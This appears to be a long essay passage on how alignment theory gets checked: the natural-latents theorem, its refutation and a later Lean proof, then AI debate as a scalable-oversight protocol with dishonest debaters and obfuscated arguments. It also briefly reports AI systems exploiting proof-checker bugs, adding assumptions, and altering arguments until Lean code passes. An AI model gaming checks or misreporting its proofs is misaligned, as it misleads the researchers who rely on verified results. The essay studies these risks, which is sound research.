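Since the 2023 critique, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have rewritten much of Wentworth's theory of abstraction in terms of *natural latents*. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations, as temperature explains the readings of several thermometers. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that first set out the framework, describes the handling of approximation as a major piece missing from earlier work.

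In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted a theorem about approximate latents and a full proof of it. About two months later, two readers refuted the theorem. The following August, Lorell published a computer-checked proof of the result that the theorem was supposed to support, though he had not read the new proof closely.

### A coin shared by two cards

Suppose a machine flips coin A and prints the result on two cards, X and Y. It then flips coin B and prints the result on X, and flips coin C and prints the result on Y. The cards have only A in common.

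A natural latent is a summary Λ of what X and Y share, and it has to meet two conditions. *Mediation* means that X gives no further information about Y to someone who already knows Λ. *Redundancy* means, roughly, that either card alone is enough to recover Λ. Information theory has standard symbols for both. I(X;Y|Λ) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who knows Λ, and H(Λ|X) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X. Λ is a **deterministic natural latent** with error at most ε if

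I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε.

For a **stochastic natural latent**, weaker conditions replace the last two:

I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X|Y) ≤ ε.

Λ may now contain randomness that neither card determines, as long as someone who has seen one card would learn almost nothing more about Λ from the other. The table compares four possible summaries of the cards. D is a fourth coin, unrelated to either card. Where the two cards give different redundancy errors, the table shows the larger one.

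| Summary | Mediation error | Redundancy error, stochastic version | Redundancy error, deterministic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A together with D | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A blank | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Everything on card X | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Real cases are approximate, and *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of a die of unknown bias. Once someone knows the bias, the first 1,000 rolls give no further information about the next 1,000. Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias quite precisely.

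### One theorem in two notations

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y but explain them with different latents. Bob's latent Λ satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent Γ is a deterministic natural latent, then Λ determines Γ, at least approximately, whatever else Bob's model contains. This guarantee requires that X and Y each determine Γ, because Bob might use either one as his latent.

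The paper states and proves this with network diagrams that serve as equations. "Γ ← Λ → Γ", for example, means that Λ determines Γ. Wentworth and Lorell call this notation slightly unusual, since a variable normally appears only once in such a diagram. A reader who wanted to understand the theorem better redid it in ordinary information theory. In that language, the case of two observations comes down to one line:

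H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y).

To see why, suppose someone knows Λ but is unsure about Γ. Seeing X would remove part of that uncertainty and leave at most H(Γ|X). The part removed is no more than the information X gives this person about Y and Γ together. That information is the sum of I(X;Y|Λ) and whatever X adds about Γ once Y is also known. The second term is at most H(Γ|Y). If the three errors on the right are small, Bob's latent leaves little doubt about Alice's.

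The reader thought both versions had advantages, since the algebra is shorter and the diagrams work directly with causal structure. Someone who knew information theory could translate the diagrams without the authors' help, but one reader's exercise can't show how many others the diagrams put off. The mistake in the August theorem was unrelated to the diagrams.

### A factor of nine

Wentworth and Lorell preferred deterministic latents. An earlier paper of theirs had used stochastic latents, and in the forum version of *Natural Latents* they called that paper "mediocre" because every result needed a confusing caveat. But stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

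They therefore wanted to prove that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one with a comparable error. One reader gave the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. The temperature can be a stochastic latent, but nobody can tell the exact temperature from a mirror. The corresponding deterministic latent only records whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if goose pimples appear over roughly the same range of temperatures.

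In April 2025 the two offered $500 for a proof. Four months later they closed the offer with their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". They had been stuck on the problem for most of that time and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

The proof relied on a theorem from Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Start with a variable Λ whose two stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. Discard its value and draw a new one, Λ′, using only the probabilities that Y gives for Λ. X can't add anything about Λ′ for someone who has seen Y, so one redundancy error is now exactly zero. The theorem was that the other grows by at most a factor of nine:

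I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ 9ε.

This is plausible because X and Y contain nearly the same information about Λ, so it shouldn't matter much which of them supplies the new value. The proof had three steps.

1. **Make the errors tiny.** Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This multiplies all the errors by the same small number, so their ratios don't change. If the bound failed anywhere, it would also fail for some case with tiny errors, and it is enough to rule those out.
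2. **Replace the divergence with a distance.** The errors are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure the cost of using one set of probabilities, Q, to predict outcomes that really follow another, P. KL divergence doesn't obey the ordinary rules of distance. When P and Q are close, though, it is about twice the squared straight-line distance between the square roots of their probabilities.
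3. **Add up the distances.** Three short moves lead from one of the relevant distributions to the other. If each has length at most s, the whole route has length at most 3s. Errors go with the square of distance, so the new error is at most 3² = 9 times the old one.

Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for bad cases. In the worst case they accepted, the new error was about four times the sum of the two old errors, which implied that the true factor was at most about 8. They thought a better argument could reduce the 9 to a 4.

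### Two readers who wanted a better bound

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) how they had planned to try for the $500 as practice in this kind of proof. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof just before Gillen and Harwood started, so the pair decided to study it and improve its constant. After about 20 hours of work, they found a fatal flaw in one step.

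One of the two readers wrote in the comments on the theorem that they had gone through the proof carefully and "felt confident of every step". They found the flaw only when they ran a numerical search, hoping for evidence that a tighter bound was possible, and it produced a case that broke the existing bound. The same reader was convinced that this was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. They eventually recomputed the example with software that can carry as many digits as needed, and the ratio was still above 10.

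Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own search, with almost all the probability on a single outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. Both pairs distrusted correct output because they trusted the proof. Their suspicion was understandable, because the high-precision software turned out to have a bug that occasionally lost digits.

A simpler case than theirs shows the problem. Alarm Y rings on two out of every trillion days. Alarm X rings on half of those days and never without Y. Let Λ record whether X rang. Someone who listens to X knows Λ exactly. For someone who listens only to Y, Λ is as uncertain as a coin flip on the two days in a trillion when Y rings and certain on the rest, so the error is 2 × 10⁻¹² bits.

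Resampling Λ from Y gives Λ′, which is "no" if Y is silent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" if Y rings. On one day in two trillion, Λ′ is "yes" although X was silent. That "yes" is a surprise of about 41 bits to someone who heard only X, but one bit to someone who also heard Y. Hearing Y therefore reduces the surprise by about 40 bits on such a day, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ bits on average. The error has grown about tenfold, and rarer alarms would make the ratio arbitrarily large. The theorem required every combination of outcomes to be possible, but giving the missing ones a far smaller chance would barely change these numbers.

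The original Λ in this example is already a good deterministic latent, because X determines it exactly and Y almost always does. The example therefore refutes the resampling theorem but not the larger conjecture. It also doesn't affect Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, which doesn't use resampling.

### Small is not the same as close

Gillen and Harwood traced the failure to how the first two steps fit together. The approximation in step 2 needs the difference between P and Q to be small relative to P. Step 1 shrinks the difference, but it shrinks the probabilities by the same factor, so the difference relative to P is unchanged.

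For example, suppose P gives an event a 10% chance and Q gives it 0.1%. The true divergence is 0.37 (in natural-logarithm units), and the approximation gives 0.17. Dividing both chances by 100 reduces the true value to 0.0036 and the approximation to 0.0016. Both are now tiny, but the true value is still more than twice the approximation, and reducing the chances further won't bring the ratio closer to 1.

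One of the authors first replied that the problem wasn't obviously fatal, because the neglected term does go to zero. It does, but the term they had kept goes to zero just as fast, so the neglected one remains the same fraction of the total. After a day with the code and the algebra, the authors accepted the refutation and helped the pair strengthen the counterexamples until the ratio had no upper limit. They thought there was a more than 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

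Another commenter had found everything clear except step 1, which felt like magic and made them suspicious. The authors agreed that it was a powerful technique and explained how they had thought of it. That exchange came closer to the flaw than any of the comments on the main theorem, in which readers offered congratulations and one shared a summary after reading only the recap.

This counts as a real check by the standard set out at the start, because named people other than the authors worked through the proof and published a counterexample. They could follow the notation. The mistake was in a basic calculus approximation, and it went unnoticed for two months, probably because few readers had a reason to spend 20 hours on the proof. Gillen and Harwood did, because they wanted to improve the result. ARIA paid for Harwood's work.

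### A repair with a different measure

Lorell published a partial repair on 31 October 2025, about two weeks after the refutation. Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) measures errors differently. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with the average of the two:

JS(P,Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q).

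Its square root is a true distance, so Lorell could bound the total change by adding up the distances of the individual steps, without shrinking or approximating anything. If the two redundancy errors start at ε₁ and ε₂, resampling from one variable makes the first zero and the second at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both start at ε, this bound is 9ε, which has the same factor of 9 as the failed theorem. He proved a similar bound for mediation.

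The alarms are not a counterexample to this version. M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P gives it, so no surprise measured against M can exceed one bit, which rules out the rare 41-bit surprise.

Lorell was unsure whether he had proved the right thing. KL divergence measures how much worse predictions are when made with the wrong model, and one would expect a mind to minimize that when choosing its concepts. The Jensen-Shannon version seemed somewhat ad hoc to him, and he wanted a better reason for using it than the fact that the proof worked. One commenter objected to picking a divergence for its convenient properties, because each definition has a specific meaning. Another had a language model write a program to search for counterexamples and reported that it found none, but admitted not having read the program.

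After some back and forth with a language model, Wentworth and Lorell also proved that forcing a distribution to satisfy both redundancy conditions in turn introduces no more error, measured by KL divergence, than the sum of the errors from imposing each condition separately. This wasn't enough to prove the original conjecture.

Harwood and Gillen kept trying too. They noticed that a blank, a copy of X and a copy of Y are always available as crude summaries, and that the best of the three has an error equal to the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). If stochastic latents could never do much better than that, the conjecture would follow. A commenter showed that they sometimes can, using a pair of long bit strings whose first halves match and whose second halves are independent. In the smallest such example, the two cards, all three quantities are 1 bit, yet coin A is a natural latent with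 no error.

By January 2026 the two had almost proved the conjecture in one special case, where X and Y are both fair coins. In that case, the best deterministic latent had a total error at most 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. Long searches over larger systems found no clearly worse ratio. The two guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

### From 1771 to 96

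It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell posted a proof in Lean, after about a month of experiments in which he had language models write formal statements and search for proofs. The 2025 post now begins with a notice that links to it. The theorem is that for some fixed number C, any finite variables X and Y have a summary Γ, computed from them without randomness, such that for every latent Λ

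I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) ].

The left side is the total error of a deterministic latent and the right side is C times the total error of a stochastic one. Lorell considered this form stronger than the one he and Wentworth originally wanted. His proof gave C = 1771.

Such a large constant makes the theorem weak in practice. If X and Y are single bits, a blank summary has a total error of at most 1 bit. The theorem improves on a blank summary only if some stochastic latent has a total error below 1/1771 of a bit. With C = 2, the threshold would be half a bit, which real data might meet.

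Readers soon began lowering the constant. One used Anthropic's Fable model to reach 698. It later fell to 96, and the contributor who announced this was optimistic about reaching single digits soon. Others looked for cases that rule out small constants. Lorell's tests had suggested a true value of about 1.838, close to Harwood and Gillen's figure, but a Lean proof then showed that no constant below 1.948 could work. The earlier numerical searches had therefore missed the worst cases, although their results correctly suggested that the conjecture was true.

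People could use the result because its proof was checked in Lean. Another reader had spent two weeks prompting Fable to prove the same conjecture and had received a proof with a similarly large constant. This reader didn't trust the proof and asked the model to formalize it. After another week, in which the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, the reader gave up, still unsure how much of the argument was real. Lean would also have rejected the resampling proof of August 2025, because a false statement has no valid proof. On a larger scale, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and that three of those without it had already been retracted over a sign error.

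### Did it prove the right statement?

Readers still had to confirm that the theorem proved was the one Lorell intended. One said that AI systems sometimes add assumptions to make a proof easier. Another had asked two models to look for tricks and compare the formal statement with the conjecture, and neither found a problem. Someone pointed out that a model reading another model's text might share its tendencies, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

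The best evidence came from a reader who had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's post appeared. Someone wrote a small amount of code connecting this version to Lorell's proof, so that the proof established the reader's version too. The reader then checked the result with comparator, a tool that is designed to resist deliberate cheating and that Lean's public leaderboard uses to verify solutions. After that, the reader could trust the theorem without trusting anything an AI had written.

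Comparator addressed a fear some people had, which had grown over the summer, that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, reports that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, but that he had not seen an agent exploit one unless someone asked it to. Developers still recommend running important proofs through several independent checkers.

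These precautions can't help if people misread the statement. One contributor used OpenAI's GPT 5.6 to extend the theorem from two variables to any number. He checked the formal definitions and was happy with them, but then noticed that he had proved a bound for the wrong kind of latent. With many variables, redundancy can mean that any single variable is enough to recover the latent, or only that the latent can still be recovered when any one variable is left out. He wanted the first but had proved the second. The difference doesn't appear in Lorell's theorem, because leaving out one of two variables leaves exactly one. He later proved bounds for both meanings and for every case in between.

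A similar confusion affected the improved constants. When the bound of 698 was announced, a Claude model checked the code and found the proof valid. However, 698 came from an intermediate result, and the theorem that other people would import still had 1771 in it. Anyone who paired the announced constant with that theorem would have misstated it.

### A verified proof that nobody understands

Lorell published no prose version of his proof, joking that it was unfit for human company. A reader asked him why such a simple conjecture had been so hard to prove, suggesting that mathematicians might lack a theory in which the proof would be short, or that the conjecture might be unnatural. Lorell had no idea. He hadn't gone through the proof's internals very carefully, and he thought being able to skip them was both a drawback and an attraction of using Lean.

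For some purposes this hardly matters. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that, at least in theory, once a statement is correct, "only [the proof's] existence matters". He was writing about software, where someone who needs to know that a program is safe can rely on the guarantee without knowing the reasons behind it. Similarly, a researcher who only wants to replace stochastic latents with deterministic ones can use the theorem without understanding its proof.

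Lorell was trying to lower the constant partly because he expected a nearly optimal proof to reveal more about the problem. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably has little to do with why the theorem is true. He also hoped for a constructive proof, one that would show how to find the deterministic latent. The failed 2025 proof had at least offered an explanation, which was that the best latents had a simple block structure. This surprised the people who wrote the proof.

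One commenter disliked adding the errors together and wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must match the stochastic one on mediation and only its redundancy error may grow. Another posted a counterexample, written by Claude Opus 5, that was short enough to read. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 1% lower than a blank summary's, and its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. A deterministic summary can't make such a small improvement, because it is either constant, which leaves the mediation error too high, or has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. Revealing X less often can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

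The first commenter agreed that the stronger version was false and began looking for a weaker one. The counterexample shows that the errors have to be added because a deterministic latent must use one of two summaries where a random latent can mix them. People could learn this from a few lines of algebra, but they can't easily extract a reason like this from the thousands of lines of Lean that contain a proof of the sum version.

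Lorell published no prose explanation of the proof, and one would need checking too, even next to valid Lean code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written argument. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until the code passes, and the published explanation may then describe a different argument.

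His theorem may also matter less than he and Wentworth once thought. The contributor who extended it to many variables didn't consider it particularly important for the wider theory of abstraction. He kept working on it because it was a fun challenge, using a great many tokens but little of his own time. Another reader promised, with some regret, to take as long as needed to understand the proof once someone reached the small constant.

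## AI debate: alignment theory written as complexity theory

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise an AI system whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers would train the systems by rewarding them for winning. A false argument should contain at least one false step. If the opposing system can point to that step, the judge has to check only that one.

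The three also proved a theorem about debate in the language of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. A judge and two debaters fit easily into that framework. Debate theory was thus written from the start in terms that other researchers used, while infra-Bayesianism took about five years to reach a learning theory conference in such terms.

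### What a weak judge can decide

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes.

Complexity theorists have long used a halving trick that lets a judge settle a dispute about a long computation by checking a single step. Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after about a million steps. She writes down what she says the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one half of her account contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then writes down the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After 20 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it. Even a run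 of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would take only 1,000 rounds.

However, an honest Alice has to know what the memory contains halfway through those 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no real system could work out. This problem doesn't arise in the 2018 model because both debaters have unlimited computing power. If their computing power were limited, a dishonest debater might quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. The theorem therefore gave little reason to expect real systems to learn to be honest by debating.

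### Making honesty affordable

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, fixed this flaw for a smaller class of problems. In their protocols the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The term "doubly efficient" comes from research on handing a computation to an untrusted machine, where both the machine's work and the checking must be efficient. Shafi Goldwasser, who later co-founded RESI, started that research with Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum.

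In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If Alice drafts a long legal contract, she and Bob both have to go through the whole document, but the judge answers only one question about one passage. The protocol works only for reasoning that people could check in full given enough time.

Complexity theorists already knew that a single prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Those proofs need an exact description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it works. The single-prover theorems fail for computations that consult an oracle, but the debate theorems still hold, so theorists say the debate theorems "relativize".

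### When the judges disagree

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. In the 2023 paper's main theorem, the oracle therefore answers "yes" to each question with some probability. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows written instructions, and one of them tells her to leave out studies with clear flaws. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability of a "yes", given the earlier steps that matter. For example, she might say that a human rater has a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in a particular study.
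2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part, which makes the result fair if either debater chose fairly.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the protocol records a "yes". Otherwise it records a "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%.
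5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

Alice could try to cheat with errors too small to notice. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgments that are all certain to be "yes". If Alice gives each of them a probability of 99.9%, the judge would need a great many raters to show she was wrong. But the chance that all 1,000 come out "yes" falls from 100% to about 37%. The theorem limits this with a number K, requiring that if the probability of every judgment shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. In this example K would have to be more than 600.

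The theorem gives two guarantees. *Completeness* means that if the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that if the right answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps that probability to at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result can make mistakes as rare as desired. For reasoning of T steps, each honest debater's work grows like K² × T log T, while the number of human judgments grows like K² and doesn't depend on T.

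That number can still be enormous. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments to settle one objection. A more careful proof could probably reduce that number a lot, as with the constant of 1771 in the natural-latents theorem. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, so it wouldn't save effort on arguments like the chain of 1,000 judgments.

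### The Lean formalization

Brown-Cohen and colleagues submitted their preprint on 23 November 2023. Four days later, in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) told Lean users that he had formalized the preprint's main theorem. He called it "a fairly simple theorem" that had been fun to formalize. According to the preprint, he did it mainly to learn the new version of Lean.

Irving had to decide how to represent the oracle and probability. In his code, a computation can query an oracle but has no access to its workings, so Lean can count each participant's queries. He allowed only probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, because he kept having to prove that averages existed when he used Lean's general theory.

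The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists what the proof leaves out. The proof counts only oracle questions as time and doesn't cover memory. The code also takes its random numbers from a trusted outside source, so Lean never checked that Alice and Bob can generate fair random numbers together. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger in one respect, because the condition on K must hold only for the question under debate, not for every possible question.

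Neither the preprint nor the project description reports that formalization exposed an error. The constants in the code differ from the printed ones, and the authors tell readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". Eric Wieser, who was not an author, reviewed the code and suggested many improvements. By the standard set out at the start, at least the parts of the theorem that the code covers have been checked unusually well.

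The standard vocabulary didn't make the theorem clear to everyone. When Irving posted the news in a channel for mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of 5. He may have been joking. Irving replied almost at once that they were probabilities of success, which only had to be above 1/2, and that a well-known complexity class has a similar definition. The second 3/5 was Bob's chance of winning when the answer is "no"; the paper instead gives his 2/5 chance of losing. Irving could settle the question in two sentences because Buzzard could look up the complexity class.

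### Flaws that neither debater can find

The 2023 protocols require Alice to write an argument that people could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about the paper, explains why this may be impossible. A model might solve a problem quickly with shortcuts learned from its training data, even though an argument that people could follow would be too long for anyone to write.

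An obvious remedy is for Alice to split her claim into smaller ones, for Bob to pick one he thinks is false, and for Alice to split that one in turn. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a way to defeat this method, which she called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know one of the ranges must contain a factor. But to find out which one, Bob would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible, so he can't tell which claim to attack.

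In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave Bob the easier job of estimating the probability that each claim is true, instead of finding the false one. Alice then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden one false claim among 100 and neither of them can find it, Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only one percentage point, so she gets almost no reward.

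The proof shows that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth, using only somewhat more computing power than she has. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. An honest Alice also needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. If no stable argument exists, she may be unable to win even when she is right. This requirement limits the protocol's usefulness but doesn't make it unsafe, because a dishonest Alice still gains nothing.

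### What forum readers disputed

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the protocol on the Alignment Forum and drew 17 comments. The commenters argued about whether the protocol's assumptions were realistic. None said they had given up on the mathematics, as many readers of infra-Bayesianism had.

Barnes was "really impressed by the technical work" but found the paper's title a bit misleading. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post and shouldn't much change people's minds about how serious the problem was. She considered the stability condition strong. It excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that fails if a single step is wrong. She was also more excited about experiments than about further pure theory. She understood the result, so clearer writing would not have changed her doubts about how much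 it mattered.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two debaters have access to the same heuristics, as they would if both were copies of one model. The commenter replied that this wasn't mentioned anywhere. The paper did include the assumption, using a set of functions named 𝒜 to represent the shared heuristics, but Irving was surprised to find that the word "heuristic" was missing from the final text. He and his colleagues had taken the assumption for granted for years. Readers can miss an assumption expressed only as a symbol, even when the surrounding notation is standard, and one sentence of English would have prevented the confusion.

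A third reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as a tendency to find unpleasant claims improbable. Alice chooses the claims, so she could choose ones that make the judge contradict himself and then penalize Bob for either disagreeing with the judge or being inconsistent. Irving agreed that bias was a big issue. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error but didn't claim that this one did.

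People have kept working on these assumptions. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* formalizes what goes wrong when the evidence isn't independent. Its author doesn't work on debate and posted the result partly because no expert had checked it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou, both at Harvard, trained language-model agents on the protocol in what they describe as its first end-to-end test.

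The 17 comments were well informed, but none mentioned that the main theorem in the first version of the paper was false as stated. The error was in the definition of stability, the condition that Barnes had discussed at length. Three theorists from UC Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found the error by working through the proof, fixed it, and joined the paper as authors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* now describes the correction in a footnote. Its acknowledgements also thank Lean for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

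### Complexity theorists take up the problem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the doubly-efficient debate paper at ICML in July 2024. Complexity theorists have worked on the subject since then, including in three papers from 2026.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate a judge needs to read. The colleagues include Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, who had helped prove a celebrated theorem about checking proofs. In a simple debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit of about a million gates, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's output and two inputs. The paper proves that for any problem efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only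 logarithmically with the input size. It also shows that for many problems, proving that a judge must read slightly more than this would establish a better lower limit on circuit size than any known at the time, which might matter to complexity theorists with no interest in AI safety.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler replacement for prover-estimator debate. Alice again splits her claim, and Bob can either check one of the parts or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If his objection is correct, Alice loses.

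One example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has a good chance of finding one by picking at random. The table compares this argument with two more sensitive ones.

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would make her conclusion false | Chance that one random check finds an error |
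|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 1% |

If Alice splits claims in the first way five times in a row, the full argument contains about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. Bob can pick at random each time, without knowing which claims are false, and still have at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at a false one, so a few thousand debates would almost certainly expose her. In the 2025 protocol, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's in complicated ways. The 2025 protocol also guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, whereas the newer one guarantees it for each question.

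Li and colleagues could do this because they recognized that stability is what complexity theorists call bounded *fractional block sensitivity*. Complexity theorists had already linked it to the number of questions a verifier must ask to check an untrusted proof. This connection helped Li and colleagues prove that if an argument is too sensitive for their protocol, no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box will do much better. Their paper, which built new theorems on the connection, came about 16 months after the 2025 preprint. By comparison, the inventors of infra-Bayesianism took about two years just to report that economists already had their update rule.

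The paper that departs furthest from debate is *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT. Kalai is the cryptographer whose earlier work with Goldwasser and Rothblum inspired the 2023 model. Debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that developers can rely on this, and ask whether a single prover would be enough.

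Other theorists had proved that a single prover isn't enough for some computations that consult an oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the result changes only if more than 1% of the answers are false. If the result is wrong, a judge who checks 300 answers at random has less than a 5% chance of missing every false one. The prover could still cheat by changing earlier answers after learning which later ones the judge will check. To prevent this, the prover must first send the judge short checksums of all its answers.

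By the standard set out earlier, *How to Avoid Debate*, which ICML accepted in 2026, adopts the problem from the 2023 paper but doesn't build on the solution. It uses the same model of an efficient prover, a more efficient verifier and an oracle, and the same legal contract example, but its proofs don't depend on the debate theorems. Li and colleagues do build directly on earlier debate theory, though one of debate's inventors is a coauthor. They also compare their condition with the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues and show that in a single round of debate, robustness is a special case of theirs. Within about three months, two groups working on the same problem could relate their results in a short footnote.

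### Other reasons for the uptake

Debate theory has spread much further among outsiders than infra-Bayesianism, but notation is only one of the differences between the two. The 2023 preprint came from one of the best-known AI companies, so it would have attracted readers in almost any notation.

Funding also helped. Irving moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project supported Chen, Kalai and Xi. In the forum discussion he invited academics to apply for grants of up to £200,000. Scott Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported Li. The MIT authors came from outside alignment, but an alignment programme helped pay for their work, so their involvement is weaker evidence of spontaneous interest than their affiliations suggest. Still, funding alone can't explain the difference, because infra-Bayesianism has had public money too.

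Complexity theorists could read the debate papers because they knew the symbols, but they also knew the questions and already had techniques for answering them. This makes it hard to tell how much the notation helped and how much the existing field did. A paper on debate in invented symbols would show which mattered more, but nobody seems to have written one. Still, readable notation alone wasn't enough to improve the 2025 protocol. Li and colleagues also had to know about fractional block sensitivity, which someone from another field might not have thought of even after reading every line of the 2025 paper.

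Publication on a forum doesn't seem to have done much to keep theorists from using alignment work. Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in an Alignment Forum post, and the theorists in Texas, Berkeley and MIT all cite it. Chen and colleagues took the main requirement for their work from another post, in which Irving and Simon Marshall argued that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Both posts contained something a complexity theorist could turn into a theorem.

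## What outside experts said when asked to read the work

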